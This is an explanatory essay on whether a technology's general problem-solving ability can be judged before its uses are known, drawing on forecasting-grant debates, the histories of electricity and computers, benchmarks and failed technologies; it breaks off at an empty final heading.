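# Can general problem-solving ability be assessed before its problems are known?

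## The argument from unforeseen uses and the objection to it

Proponents of the argument from unforeseen uses hold that a technology able to solve many kinds of problem deserves more support than its present uses would justify, because people will later find uses for it that nobody can foresee today. People have made this argument for basic research, for computers and, more recently, for artificial intelligence (AI). Critics reply that nobody can check beforehand whether a technology has this ability, so the same argument could be used to defend anything.

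### The argument in steps

1. Some tools can solve problems of many different kinds.
2. The makers and early assessors of such tools did not foresee most of their eventual uses.
3. An assessor who counts only present uses therefore leaves out most of what such a tool will do.
4. So that assessor sets the tool's value too low.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, and much of the historical evidence for that step comes from the economist Nathan Rosenberg. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, Rosenberg (1996) describes how patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to communications. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic cable, in 1988, carried 40,000. Marconi expected steamship companies and navies to use radio for private messages between two points,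 and did not think of broadcasting. Doctors first prescribed beta-blockers for two heart conditions and now prescribe them for more than twenty conditions, some unrelated to the heart. Rosenberg gives similar examples from electricity and computers.

Rosenberg calls this evidence anecdotal and says that he deliberately chose many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. He also says that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. Step 2 therefore describes tools that had already succeeded, while a funder looking at a new tool does not yet know whether it will succeed, as the laser did, or fail. People also predict uses that never arrive. In a published comment on Rosenberg's essay, the economic historian Joel Mokyr points out that people in the mid-twentieth century expected space travel to be common by the 1990s. If assessors imagine uses that never arrive about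 as often as they miss uses that do, step 4 no longer follows. Even where it does follow, it shows only that present uses understate a tool's value, not by how much.

Critics tend to run three complaints together, and they need separate names.

- The measurement objection: nobody can measure an ability to solve problems without specifying the problems.
- The valuation objection: nobody can estimate what a tool is worth without knowing its uses.
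- The blank-cheque objection: nobody can ever show a promise of unforeseen benefits to be false, since the benefits may always lie further ahead, so the promise can justify funding without end.

A person can accept any one of these and reject the other two.

### Hiring someone before the job exists

Suppose a doctor hires an office manager six months before her clinic opens, when nobody knows what the job will involve. She gives each candidate an hour to sort out a muddled staff rota. A candidate who succeeds has shown a *capability*, something a person or system can do under stated conditions. But the doctor would like to find *general capability*, the capability to solve problems of many kinds, including kinds that nobody specified beforehand. Her verdict on a candidate is an *advance assessment*, a judgement of capability or value that someone makes before knowing the problems.

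The doctor knows roughly which problems the manager may meet and how likely each one is. Rota trouble will come up most weeks and a flooded basement perhaps once in ten years. The set of problems the manager may meet, with a probability or weight for each, is the *problem distribution*. An *unforeseen use* is one that the doctor did not list. For example, if the new manager happens to speak Portuguese and ends up interpreting for patients, that use is unforeseen even though the patients knew about the language problem all along.

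The doctor might also notice that candidates who do well on the rota tend to do well on a draft budget and a letter of complaint. She could infer a single underlying quantity, a *common factor*, from these correlated scores and hope that it carries over to tasks she never set. Her hope depends partly on *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. An hour with a rota may mostly measure how calm a candidate is in interviews. Finally, hiring a generalist lets her settle the job description later, when she knows more. The value of being able to choose later is called *option value*.

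The measurement objection looks too strong in this setting. A handful of tasks from a roughly known range is some evidence about the rest of the range, and how good the evidence is depends on how closely the later problems resemble the trial ones. The valuation objection is harder to shake off. A superb negotiator is worth little to a clinic whose landlord never quarrels. (There is a safety version of the worry too: a doctor who cannot list the manager's tasks cannot list the possible mistakes either.)

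Real technologies also show that judging capability is separate from judging value. Rosenberg calls Concorde a spectacular success in flight performance, but it cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. Engineers could measure its speed precisely without learning whether enough passengers would pay for it. With the jet engine, the problem was fully specified and nobody doubted what a light, powerful aircraft engine would be worth, but a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences misjudged the capability. In 1940 it judged a gas turbine for aircraft impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against slightly over one pound for existing engines. Within a year the British were running one at 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

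The number of sectors that use a tool is also a poor measure of the range of things it can do. Economists define a *general-purpose technology* as one that firms use across many sectors, that improves over time and that prompts further inventions. This definition largely describes what happened to a technology after its invention. A padlock does the same thing in every industry, while a very versatile office manager may work for one clinic all her life. Adoption also depends on price, imagination and other inventions. Telephone companies, for example, had no particular use for the laser until they had suitable optical fibre.

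### The dispute over forecasting grants

A recent dispute over philanthropic money illustrates all of this with quantitative forecasting, a tool whose value is still in doubt. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, describes forecasting as estimating the odds of future events and later checking the estimates against what happened. Forecasting has many enthusiasts in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how money and effort can do the most good.

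*New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced in February 2024 that the grantmaker had made forecasting an official focus area, with the aim of improving high-stakes decisions. Tereick wrote that the team was still unsure which type of project was most promising and would probably fund a variety. Earlier grants had included about $8 million to a University of Maryland laboratory for two forecasting platforms, $6.3 million to the Forecasting Research Institute and $8.5 million to Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for world events. Several readers asked what the money was for. One of them, Marcus Abramovitch, then the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction-market site Manifold, likened forecasting to the card game *Magic: The Gathering* and asked to see tangible benefits.

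Two years later, Abramovitch (2026) made the case at length in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He argues that advocates of forecasting, like promoters of blockchain, have a tool they believe in and look for uses for it, when they should start from a problem and then pick the tool. He puts effective altruist spending on forecasting at close to $100 million and says that so much money should have produced visible results by now. His comparison is demanding, since other causes can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, or to about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation. He knows of almost no case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something that matters in itself.

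The $100 million figure is rough. Abramovitch got it by adding up totals from the grantmaker's spreadsheets, and at least one entry was wrong. He had listed the Swift Centre as a recipient of millions, but it replied that it had received no such sum and earned most of its income from clients. He accepted the correction. For scale, Tereick had put forecasting at about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending.

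The measurement objection hardly comes up in this dispute. Forecasting is unusually easy to score, since the event either happens or does not, and Abramovitch's own ranking is a measurement of this kind. The objection still has some force, because a good score on one range of questions did not carry over to another. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying to Abramovitch, admitted disappointment with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions, who have often underestimated progress in AI.

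The disagreement is almost entirely about value. The founder of a company that has run forecasting projects for more than 150 firms, agencies and think tanks wrote that clients left because too few employees took part or because senior managers ignored the results, never because the predictions were too inaccurate. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the forecaster Sempere (2026) makes a similar complaint about prediction markets in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*. He thinks these markets have struggled to connect with real decisions and that their operators may be tempted to turn them into casinos.

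Abramovitch's critics gave several kinds of answer, not all to the same objection. One reader conceded that starting from a tool almost never works and has wasted a great deal of investment. But the reader said that a half-developed tool can save years of work when a problem does come along, and that blockchain itself is beginning to find a use in tracking critical minerals. This reply addresses the valuation objection by giving a reason to think an unassigned tool has some worth, which is option value in the sense above. However, it doesn't establish how much the tool is worth, and it applies equally to every half-built tool that nobody will ever use. The reader acknowledged this and added that it was no reason to fund any given project.

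The same reader observed that light bulbs, carbon fibre and steam engines went through decades or generations of failure before they made a large impact. This answers the demand for results *by now*, because a first decade without results does not prove a tool worthless. It does not answer the blank-cheque objection, because a tool that will never work has the same early record. Two of the examples also support Abramovitch's view better than the reader's. Inventors built the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines, and according to Rosenberg people long regarded it as only a pump. The makers of light bulbs also started from a problem, as Abramovitch recommends, since they wanted light. The steam engine's wider uses came after it was already useful as a pump. The laser would have been a better example, since it came out of pure research and replaced nothing obvious.

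The institute's chief executive instead compared this kind of research to the work of think tanks or statistical sites such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are diffuse and hard to trace to a particular decision. He was also answering the valuation objection, by claiming that the value exists but is hard to count. He said that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that he could not publish the details, so outsiders cannot assess these successes. His one public example was a forecasting tournament on existential risk. Participants predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and this partly inspired the grantmaker to invite proposals for better ones. This influence is traceable but modest, and the organisation influenced was the same one that was funding forecasting research.

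Other readers rejected the phrase "solution seeking a problem". One had plenty of important questions that needed better forecasts and blamed the field for failing to turn dollars into answers. An economist said she used forecasts to work out how many subjects an experiment needs and would no longer run one without them. Abramovitch responded that asking three smart people would do as well. The economist replied that asking a few experts is itself forecasting, and that research on forecasting is how anyone knows that five opinions already capture much of the gain from averaging. These replies answer the valuation objection by naming the uses. They also answer the blank cheque objection, since somebody can check whether the experiments came out better. But they do not support the argument from unforeseen uses, because if known problems justify the spending, the defence no longer needs unknown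 ones.

The blank-cheque objection still stands against anyone who relies on unknown uses. Abramovitch applies it to "hits-based giving", the practice of accepting many failed grants for the sake of a few enormous successes. He argues that a funder who reasons this way has to stop when the successes fail to appear. A staff member at the charity Founders Pledge, who shared much of his scepticism, answered that far too little time had passed to tell. Neither named a date for judging the results, and without one their disagreement cannot be settled. Tereick had come closer to setting one in 2024, when he wrote about how the grantmaker might judge the programme in five to ten years. Attaching dates to promises, or releasing money in stages, makes it possible to see when a programme has failed, which an open-ended promise does not allow.

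Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, a little over two years after the programme was announced, and gave no reason in its notice. So funding need not continue indefinitely just because nobody has refuted the promise behind it. But key forecasting grants continue through other funds, including one devoted to AI. Abramovitch, who welcomed the closure, expects these grants to total at least $5 million in 2026 or 2027.

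## What could be measured and foreseen about electricity and computers

People who defend a technology on the grounds that it will have unforeseen uses often cite electricity and computers. Both have long enough histories that historians can check what engineers could measure before anyone knew the later uses, which uses people expected or missed, and how long the gains took to arrive. These histories show how much evidence an assessor had at the time, but not how often betting on unforeseen uses fails, because both technologies succeeded.

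### Electric light and electric motors

An engineer in the 1880s could measure much about electricity without knowing what it would be used for. Voltage was measured the same way whether the current fed a lamp or a loom, and a ten-horsepower motor could deliver that power to any shaft. In principle, the price of a unit of current didn't depend on its use either.

Lighting paid for the first electrical systems. Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street generating station in lower Manhattan in September 1882, at first to power a few hundred lamps. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983), a history of how American factories changed from steam to electric power, dates the first factory motor to about 1883. The Edison company encouraged motors because factories would draw current by day and lamps by night, so the same generators could earn money around the clock. By late 1886 American cities had 250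 motors designed by Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, and by 1889 factories had more than 15,000 horsepower of electric motors. Factory power therefore doesn't count as an unforeseen use of electricity, since the people selling the current had it in mind within a few years of Pearl Street.

People could also work out when electricity was cheaper than steam. In an 1891 lecture, Louis Bell reported that electricity was usually cheaper for small amounts of power, because small steam engines wasted fuel, but that steam was still cheaper in large plants. He expected electricity to become cheaper in some large plants too, where wires could bring in cheap power from a distance.

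These calculations were sound, but they covered a very small part of a factory's costs. Devine finds that fuel or purchased current usually made up 0.5 to 3 per cent of a product's cost. Factories that replaced steam-driven shafts with an electric motor for each group of machines typically burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal. An accountant in 1895 who valued electric drive by its fuel saving would therefore have put it at 0.1 to 0.75 per cent of production cost.

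In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that manufacturers had often found output rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workforce. These reports came from the sort of manufacturer who speaks at engineering meetings, so the average factory probably gained less. But even a tenth of that gain would have been several times the fuel saving.

### Where the factory gains came from

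In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were working, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

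At first owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. From the 1890s some factories adopted "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so that a department could run or stop by itself. Finally, under "unit drive", each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, put in skylights, and extend a building without rehanging shafts.

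Some engineers foresaw this. In 1891 H. C. Spaulding argued for separately driven groups of machines. A speaker at an engineering meeting in 1895 expected small electric cranes to revolutionise the handling of materials, and in 1904 another engineer felt "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. Most buyers, though, had bought motors for a different reason. An engineer at the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company recalled that his firm won its early customers by promising to cut their coal bills by 20 to 60 per cent, and that they then found savings nobody had promised. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

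The engineers who foresaw the gains were too optimistic about the date. The following figures are Devine's.

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving factory machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors went from almost nothing to more than half of capacity in twenty years, while output per hour grew slowly and output per unit of capital fell. In 1919, 37 years after the Pearl Street power station opened, an auditor could reasonably have reported that electrification had done little for productivity. Then in the 1920s, output per hour rose by 72 per cent and output per unit of capital by about half.

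The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites David's figure that only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light at the turn of the century, two decades after the bulb was invented. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) reports that manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital combined grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a shared cause rather than luck in a few of them.

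Several things delayed the gains. Owners would not scrap steam-era buildings that still worked, and one shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962. Toolmakers kept designing belt-driven machines. The cheap, simple alternating-current motor ran well at only one speed, which was a drawback until factories began to buy more specialised machines. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. An assessor in 1882 would have had to predict all of this to date the gains correctly.

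Even with hindsight, it is hard to say how much of the 1920s surge in productivity was due to electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and David and Wright calculate that industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Such wages gave employers a strong reason to reorganise work, whatever powered their machines. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones and used much the same motors. Britain's productivity growth in manufacturing had also risen, but only from 0.6 to 1.9 per cent a year. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to American schooling and to American managers' long experience of high wages.

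It was therefore easy to measure what electricity could do but hard to judge what that was worth. Devine attributes the extra value to how precisely electricity delivered energy where, when and in the amount that a machine needed. Engineers in the 1890s could have measured this precision too, since they knew how small a motor they could build and how steadily it ran, but to put a price on it they needed to imagine a factory without shafts. The usual unit was also a poor guide. Unit drive often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, yet the plant's peak demand for power often fell.

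Outside the factory, people supported electricity with only a vague idea of its uses. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series on the history of technology, describes a 1926 book whose author pressed for electric power on farms. The author mentioned grindstones, milking machines and the farmhouse, but had no clear idea how far electrification would go.

In the best-known forecast about electricity, which may never have happened, the politician William Gladstone asks Michael Faraday what use his discovery is, and Faraday answers that "there is every probability that you will soon be able to tax it". Today in Science History's *You will soon be able to tax it!* traces the story to the 1899 edition of a book by the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who got it from an unnamed friend of Faraday's. Lecky wrote only of "an important new discovery", and a New Zealand newspaper reprint in the Papers Past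 archive has the same wording. Later retellings changed this to electricity. Snopes, a fact-checking site, calls the anecdote apocryphal because no letter, newspaper or biography from Faraday's circle contains it. The exchange is possible, since Gladstone controlled the national budget during part of Faraday's lifetime. But even if it took place, Faraday was only expressing confidence that the discovery would have a use, without naming one.

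### Turing's proof that one machine can do the work of all

People established that computers could be general-purpose before they had built one. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical calculator that would take its instructions from punched cards. He never finished it. A speaker interviewed by WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, considers separating the calculating parts from the instructions the decisive step, because Babbage could perfect the mechanism and let others decide what to use it for.

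Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine included a worked procedure for calculating the Bernoulli numbers. She also suggested that the engine might act on things other than numbers if somebody could express the relations between them in suitable rules, and she gave composing music as an example. She was forecasting a kind of use about a century before anyone could try it, but she had no way to tell when it would happen or what it would be worth. In the same notes, she warned readers against exaggerating the engine's powers.

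In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved something much stronger. He imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape divided into squares. At each step it reads one square. A finite table of rules determines, from that symbol and the machine's internal state, what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Each table defines a different machine. *A Turing Tale* (Daylight, 2014) explains that one of Turing's examples only prints one quarter in binary: a 0, a 1 and then 0s for ever.

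A table of rules is itself a finite piece of text, so somebody can write it on a tape. Turing showed how to build a single fixed machine, U, that reads the table of any other machine M and then carries out M's steps one by one. In the form that later logicians gave to the result, for every machine M and every input x,

U(M, x) = M(x).

The words "for every machine M" cover machines that nobody had designed in 1936, including every program that anyone has since written for payroll, chess or weather forecasting. Turing did not have to list these problems to prove that one machine could handle them all.

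The measurement objection is therefore too strong as a general claim, because the proof established a very wide capability without a list of uses. But an investor would also want to know how fast U runs, what it costs to run, and whether anyone will find the right M for a given problem. The proof leaves these questions open, and some problems have no M at all. It also doesn't help in choosing between two computers, because a programmable pocket calculator with unlimited time and memory has the same range as a supercomputer.

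Few of the people building computers in the 1940s used the proof. Daylight argues that they managed well without it, and that many programmers had not heard of Turing until the logician Martin Davis published a textbook in 1958. The machines hardly looked universal. Copeland and Proudfoot write in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer* that neither Britain's Colossus of 1944 nor America's ENIAC of 1945 kept its program in memory, and that operators had to rewire part of the machine by hand for each new task. The speaker in the WGBH interview says that the builders of ENIAC and the Harvard Mark I used "general purpose" to mean that a machine could do many kinds of arithmetic and so replace perhaps 20 or 30 specialised calculators.

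### How many computers anyone would need

Someone could understand that one computer can do every job and still misjudge the demand for computers. Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, ran Britain's National Physical Laboratory, where Turing was designing a computer called the ACE. Daylight cites Darwin's statements about the ACE as evidence that Turing's idea meant a lot to some close colleagues. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) quotes Darwin as thinking it very possible, in 1946, that "one machine would suffice to solve all the problems" that the whole country put to it. He presumably reasoned that if one machine can do every job, and the jobs are the calculations that people already want, a country may need only one. He underestimated demand by a factor of many millions.

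Thomas Watson of IBM probably never said that there was a world market for about five computers. The IEEE Computer Society lists the remark, usually dated to 1943, as "probably apocryphal". IBM believes it grew out of a report that his son, Thomas Watson Jr., gave to stockholders in April 1953. IBM had taken the plans for one scientific computer, the 701, to some 20 organisations, expecting five orders, and came back with 18. The forecast was for a single model, at a rent of at least $12,000 a month, and it was less than a third of the orders IBM received. IBM had also misjudged what customers would pay. According to History of Computer Communications, an online history, the company had to double the planned rent to cover its costs, and Watson was amazed that customers accepted. A similar remark attributed to Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I, has no better support. The encyclopedia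 sidebar *An Unclear View of the Future* says he believed in 1947 that six computers would meet the needs of the United States, but it offers only that he "was quoted as saying" so.

Aiken did say that if a machine designed to solve differential equations shared its basic logic with one that makes out bills for a department store, it would be "the most amazing coincidence" he had ever met. *Differential Equations and Department Stores* (Cook, 2021) dates the remark to 1955, and Paul Ceruzzi's book *Reckoners* dates it to 1956. Davis called the remark preposterous, since Turing had proved twenty years earlier that one machine could do both jobs.

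In *Unfair to Aiken*, the philosopher Jack Copeland (2004) argues that Aiken was talking about efficiency, a context his critics had ignored. Scientific work involved a little data and a lot of processing, while billing involved a lot of data and very little processing, so a machine built for one was a poor buy for the other. The industry agreed with Aiken at the time. IBM sold the 701 for science and the 702 for business, and a reader of Cook's post adds that British business computers could have special circuits for pounds, shillings and pence. IBM didn't combine its scientific and business lines until the System/360, announced in 1964. Aiken's view of what made sense to buy held for about another decade, although Davis was right about what such machines could do.

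The doubts about selling computers at all were reasonable too. When ENIAC's designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, set out to sell them, colleagues asked how many physicists there were in the world. They also pointed to the enormous electricity bills, the vacuum tubes that kept burning out and the highly trained people needed to program a computer. The speaker in the WGBH interview says that nearly all of these objections were valid at the time. They stopped being valid as engineers replaced the tubes and made programming easier.

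### Uses that people saw coming and uses they missed

The first wave of computer uses was predictable. *Computers and Science* (2026), a draft study of American universities, examines which subjects took up computers once they reached campus. Its slides describe a database of 2,200 installations at 184 universities between 1950 and 1970. Use spread first in the physical sciences. The share of a subject's papers from 1940 to 1944 that already featured calculation by hand or by desk machine was a strong predictor of its uptake, so someone could have used published papers to draw up a decent ranking of early adopters in 1945.

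This method finds people who already do what the new tool does, so it would have missed most of what came later, including the spreadsheet. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc for the Apple II in 1979, and some businesses bought the computer in order to run the program. The problem was familiar, since clerks had ruled ledgers into rows and columns for centuries, and a machine from the 1950s could easily have done the arithmetic. But computers had been too expensive for one person to sit at one and change a figure to see what happened. An assessor in 1950 would have had to foresee the price of the hardware, and then somebody's idea for using it.

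Later still, computers took over the work of devices that nobody had thought of as calculating. Haigh and Ceruzzi (2021), in their history of modern computing, describe the computer as "dissolving" other technologies, often replacing their insides while their outward forms stay the same. Modern cameras, for example, still look like cameras but contain computers, and a survey of calculating work in 1945 would not have included photographers.

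### Why makers test speed on sample programs

All general-purpose computers can carry out the same computations in Turing's sense, so buyers compare them by speed and price. The obvious measure of speed is the time a machine takes for one basic operation. ENIAC could do about 5,000 additions a second. Like horsepower, this figure doesn't depend on what the machine is used for, but it is a worse guide than horsepower because most programs also spend time fetching data, comparing values and waiting for other equipment.

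The LINPACK test, for which the computer scientist Jack Dongarra began collecting results in the 1970s, times a computer on a complete task, solving n linear equations in n unknowns. The standard method takes about (2/3)n³ + 2n² arithmetic operations, so a machine that solves 1,000 equations in one second does about 669 million operations a second. The Top500 list has ranked the world's supercomputers by this test since 1993. The equations are "dense", meaning that nearly every unknown appears in every equation, so the processor does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. Many scientific programs do much less arithmetic on each number. A newer test called HPCG uses "sparse" equations, in which most unknowns are absent from any one equation. In November 2022 the American computer Frontier was about two and a half times as fast as Japan's Fugaku on LINPACK, but Fugaku was slightly faster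 on HPCG.

SPEC, a body that computer makers founded in 1988, tests processors on programs that people actually run, such as a compiler, which translates programmers' code into machine instructions. For each program, the tester divides the time it takes on a fixed reference machine by the time it takes on the new one. The score is the geometric mean of these ratios, which is the nth root of the product of all n ratios.

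Suppose machine A runs an equation solver four times as fast as the reference machine and a billing program no faster, while machine B runs both twice as fast. Each scores 2 if the score is the geometric mean of the two speedups. An engineering firm has work that would take the reference machine 90 hours of equations and 10 hours of billing. Machine A finishes it in 32.5 hours and machine B in 50. For a department store with 10 hours of equations and 90 hours of billing, A needs 92.5 hours and B still needs 50. Neither customer can choose a machine from the score alone, because the right choice depends on the customer's mix of problems. This is Aiken's point about science and billing again, and it is why makers still test on sample workloads and careful buyers run their own programs.

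Another problem with sample programs is that computer makers know which ones are used. SPEC's first collection included matrix300, a program that spent almost all its time multiplying matrices. Compiler writers found a way to rearrange that calculation so it ran many times faster, which raised machines' scores without speeding up other software nearly as much. SPEC dropped the program from its 1992 collection.

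These problems most affect comparisons between computers with similar capabilities. If one computer beats another on every program in a broad collection, it will probably beat it on a program that nobody has written yet. We can tell that a new laptop outclasses a computer from 1980 without knowing what the buyer will use it for. Speed tests can therefore identify large differences in capability before the uses are known, but they often can't rank similar computers. They were never meant to predict whether anyone would write a program worth running.

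### Generality that depends on the market

General computers can also become the sensible choice for fewer jobs. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2018) note that early computers were specialised and that general processors won partly for economic reasons. Their 2019 research brief describes how computers began as expensive equipment for a few high-value users such as the military. As chip makers invested in better and cheaper processors, more industries bought them, and the extra sales paid for the next round of improvements.

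Thompson and Spanuth argue that this cycle is now running backwards. When general processors improve quickly, a specialised chip is a poor investment, because ordinary chips soon catch up. If a custom chip is ten times as fast as a general one at a single task, it loses that advantage in less than seven years when general chips double in speed every two years, but keeps it for about thirty when they improve by 8 per cent a year. As progress in general processors slowed, users with large and valuable workloads moved to specialised chips. The published version of the article gives deep learning (the method behind most current AI) and Bitcoin mining as examples. This leaves fewer customers to pay for better general processors. They expect computing to split into a "fast lane" of applications with their own chips and a "slow lane" of everything else.

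Turing's proof still holds, since a specialised chip normally works alongside an ordinary processor that can run any program. But the proof is less useful to people whose programs run only on the slower ordinary processor. A chip that does fewer kinds of computation can still have many uses for its owners. For example, a chip that does little except the arithmetic of deep learning can run a single AI model that drafts letters, translates and writes software.

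### Waiting for computers to pay off

In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." By then American firms had been buying computers for more than thirty years, but productivity growth had slowed. Economists came to call this the Solow paradox.

David answered Solow in his paper on the dynamo. As History News Network summarises the argument, steam-powered factories had stacked their floors around one central engine, and a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. Perhaps firms in the 1980s were likewise fitting computers into offices designed for paper. David and Wright later estimated that by the late 1980s the American economy was about as far along with computers as its factories had been with electricity at the start of the century,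 which would mean Solow had looked too early.

The two cases differ in some ways. *General Purpose Technologies*, another comparison of the two eras, finds that electricity spread more broadly and that the productivity slowdown was stronger with information technology. Growth in American output per hour did rise in the mid-1990s, from roughly 1.5 per cent a year over the previous two decades to nearly 3 per cent for about a decade, and then slowed again.

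David and Wright, writing in the middle of that upswing, thought the history of electricity could justify saying that it was too early for disappointment. They did not think it could show that computers must eventually produce a surge, or how fast they would spread, because that depended on business decisions and public policies still to come. The forty-year wait after Pearl Street therefore does not answer the blank-cheque objection.

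## Whether two successes support a general rule

Electricity and computers show that a technology can become broadly useful in ways nobody planned. They are much weaker evidence that the next candidate will do the same, because a funder needs to know how often similarly promising technologies succeed, and that requires counting the failures too.

Lists of general-purpose technologies also leave out failed candidates, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. For example, *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives 16 examples adapted from the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, from the domestication of plants to the internet, and includes no failures.

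### What expert doubt is worth

Defenders often add that experts doubted electricity or computers too. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows when this helps their case:

odds of success after learning of the doubt = odds of success before × (share of successes that experts doubted ÷ share of failures that experts doubted)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that inventors promote 1,000 technologies as broadly useful and 50 succeed. A technology picked at random then has a 5 per cent chance of being a success.

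| Successes that experts doubted | Failures that experts doubted | Successes among all doubted technologies | Chance that a doubted technology succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 of 800 | 5% |
| 60% | 90% | 30 of 885 | 3.4% |
| 90% | 60% | 45 of 615 | 7.3% |

In the first row, experts doubted 40 of the 50 successes. That would supply many examples of bad predictions, but a doubted technology is still exactly as likely to succeed as any other. In the second row, the experts have some skill, and the technologies they doubt are less likely to succeed. Doubted technologies are more likely to succeed only in the third row, where experts doubted successes more often than failures. That could happen if experts disliked unusual ideas and unusual ideas did unusually well, but finding out would require studying the failures, and collections of bad predictions supply only the first column.

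The same reasoning applies to the claim that a technology's makers did not foresee its uses. The makers of most failed technologies did not foresee successful uses either, because there were none.

The anecdotes do show that expert doubt does not rule out success. Even the skilled experts in the second row doubted 30 of the 50 successes.

### The laser and four disappointments

The laser is probably the defenders' best example. Theodore Maiman built the first working one at Hughes Research Laboratories in California in 1960, and his assistant Irnee D'Haenens joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Doctors used a laser on a patient's eye in 1961, supermarkets began scanning barcodes with lasers in 1974, and compact disc players followed in 1982. But the joke exaggerates how little people foresaw. When Hughes announced the laser in July 1960, it suggested uses in communications,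 industry, chemistry and medicine. Hughes was right about these broad fields but did not predict products such as the checkout scanner.

Other technologies have turned out less general than predicted. In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, a program that separated its problem-solving method from the facts about any particular problem. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked up an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If it could not yet apply the operation, it set a new goal of making the operation possible. By 1969 the program had handled eleven kinds of task, including logic proofs, integration and the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle. But a person had to write out the objects, the operations and the table of differences for every new task. On larger problems,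 the number of possible steps grew too quickly for the program to search.

The General Problem Solver's makers had expected much more from this line of work. According to Baily and colleagues, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of AI, predicted in 1967 that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation (DeSantis, 2024, *Is AI a General Purpose Technology?*). Programs that handle a very wide range of problems now exist, but their developers train them on enormous amounts of text, which the General Problem Solver was not designed to use. A funder who backed that program for its breadth would have been right that machines could become general problem solvers, but wrong about the method and the date.

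Japan's Fifth Generation project had a similar aim and far more money. The trade ministry started it in 1982 as a ten-year effort to build computers that reasoned by logical inference and understood ordinary language. One goal was a translation system that would get 90 per cent of a text right and leave the rest to people. The project cost about $400 million. Its researchers built working parallel computers and a good deal of software for them, but by then ordinary commercial computers had become fast and cheap, and few customers wanted specialised ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

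Nuclear power became a large industry, but it was more expensive and had fewer uses than its promoters expected. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in 1954 that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter", though some people have since argued that he was thinking of fusion. In the early 1970s the commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000. The country had about 100 that year, which supplied a fifth of its electricity. Reactors also drive submarines and make isotopes for hospitals. But the government gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft in 1961, and a programme to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions ended in the 1970s before any were dug.

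Abramovitch argued against forecasting by comparing it to blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central record-keeper. The World Economic Forum surveyed about 800 executives and experts in 2015, and 58 per cent expected a tenth of the world's gross domestic product to be stored on blockchains by 2025. At the end of 2025 all cryptocurrencies were worth roughly $3 trillion, or less than 3 per cent of a year's world output. Uses outside finance have done worse. In November 2022 the shipping company Maersk and IBM announced that they would close their blockchain for tracking freight. That month the Australian stock exchange also abandoned a blockchain system for settling trades, at a cost of about A$250 million.

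Citing these four cases against the argument from unforeseen uses would be as selective as citing electricity for it. A fairer test needs a list of candidates written down before the results were known.

### Old forecasts that people went back to score

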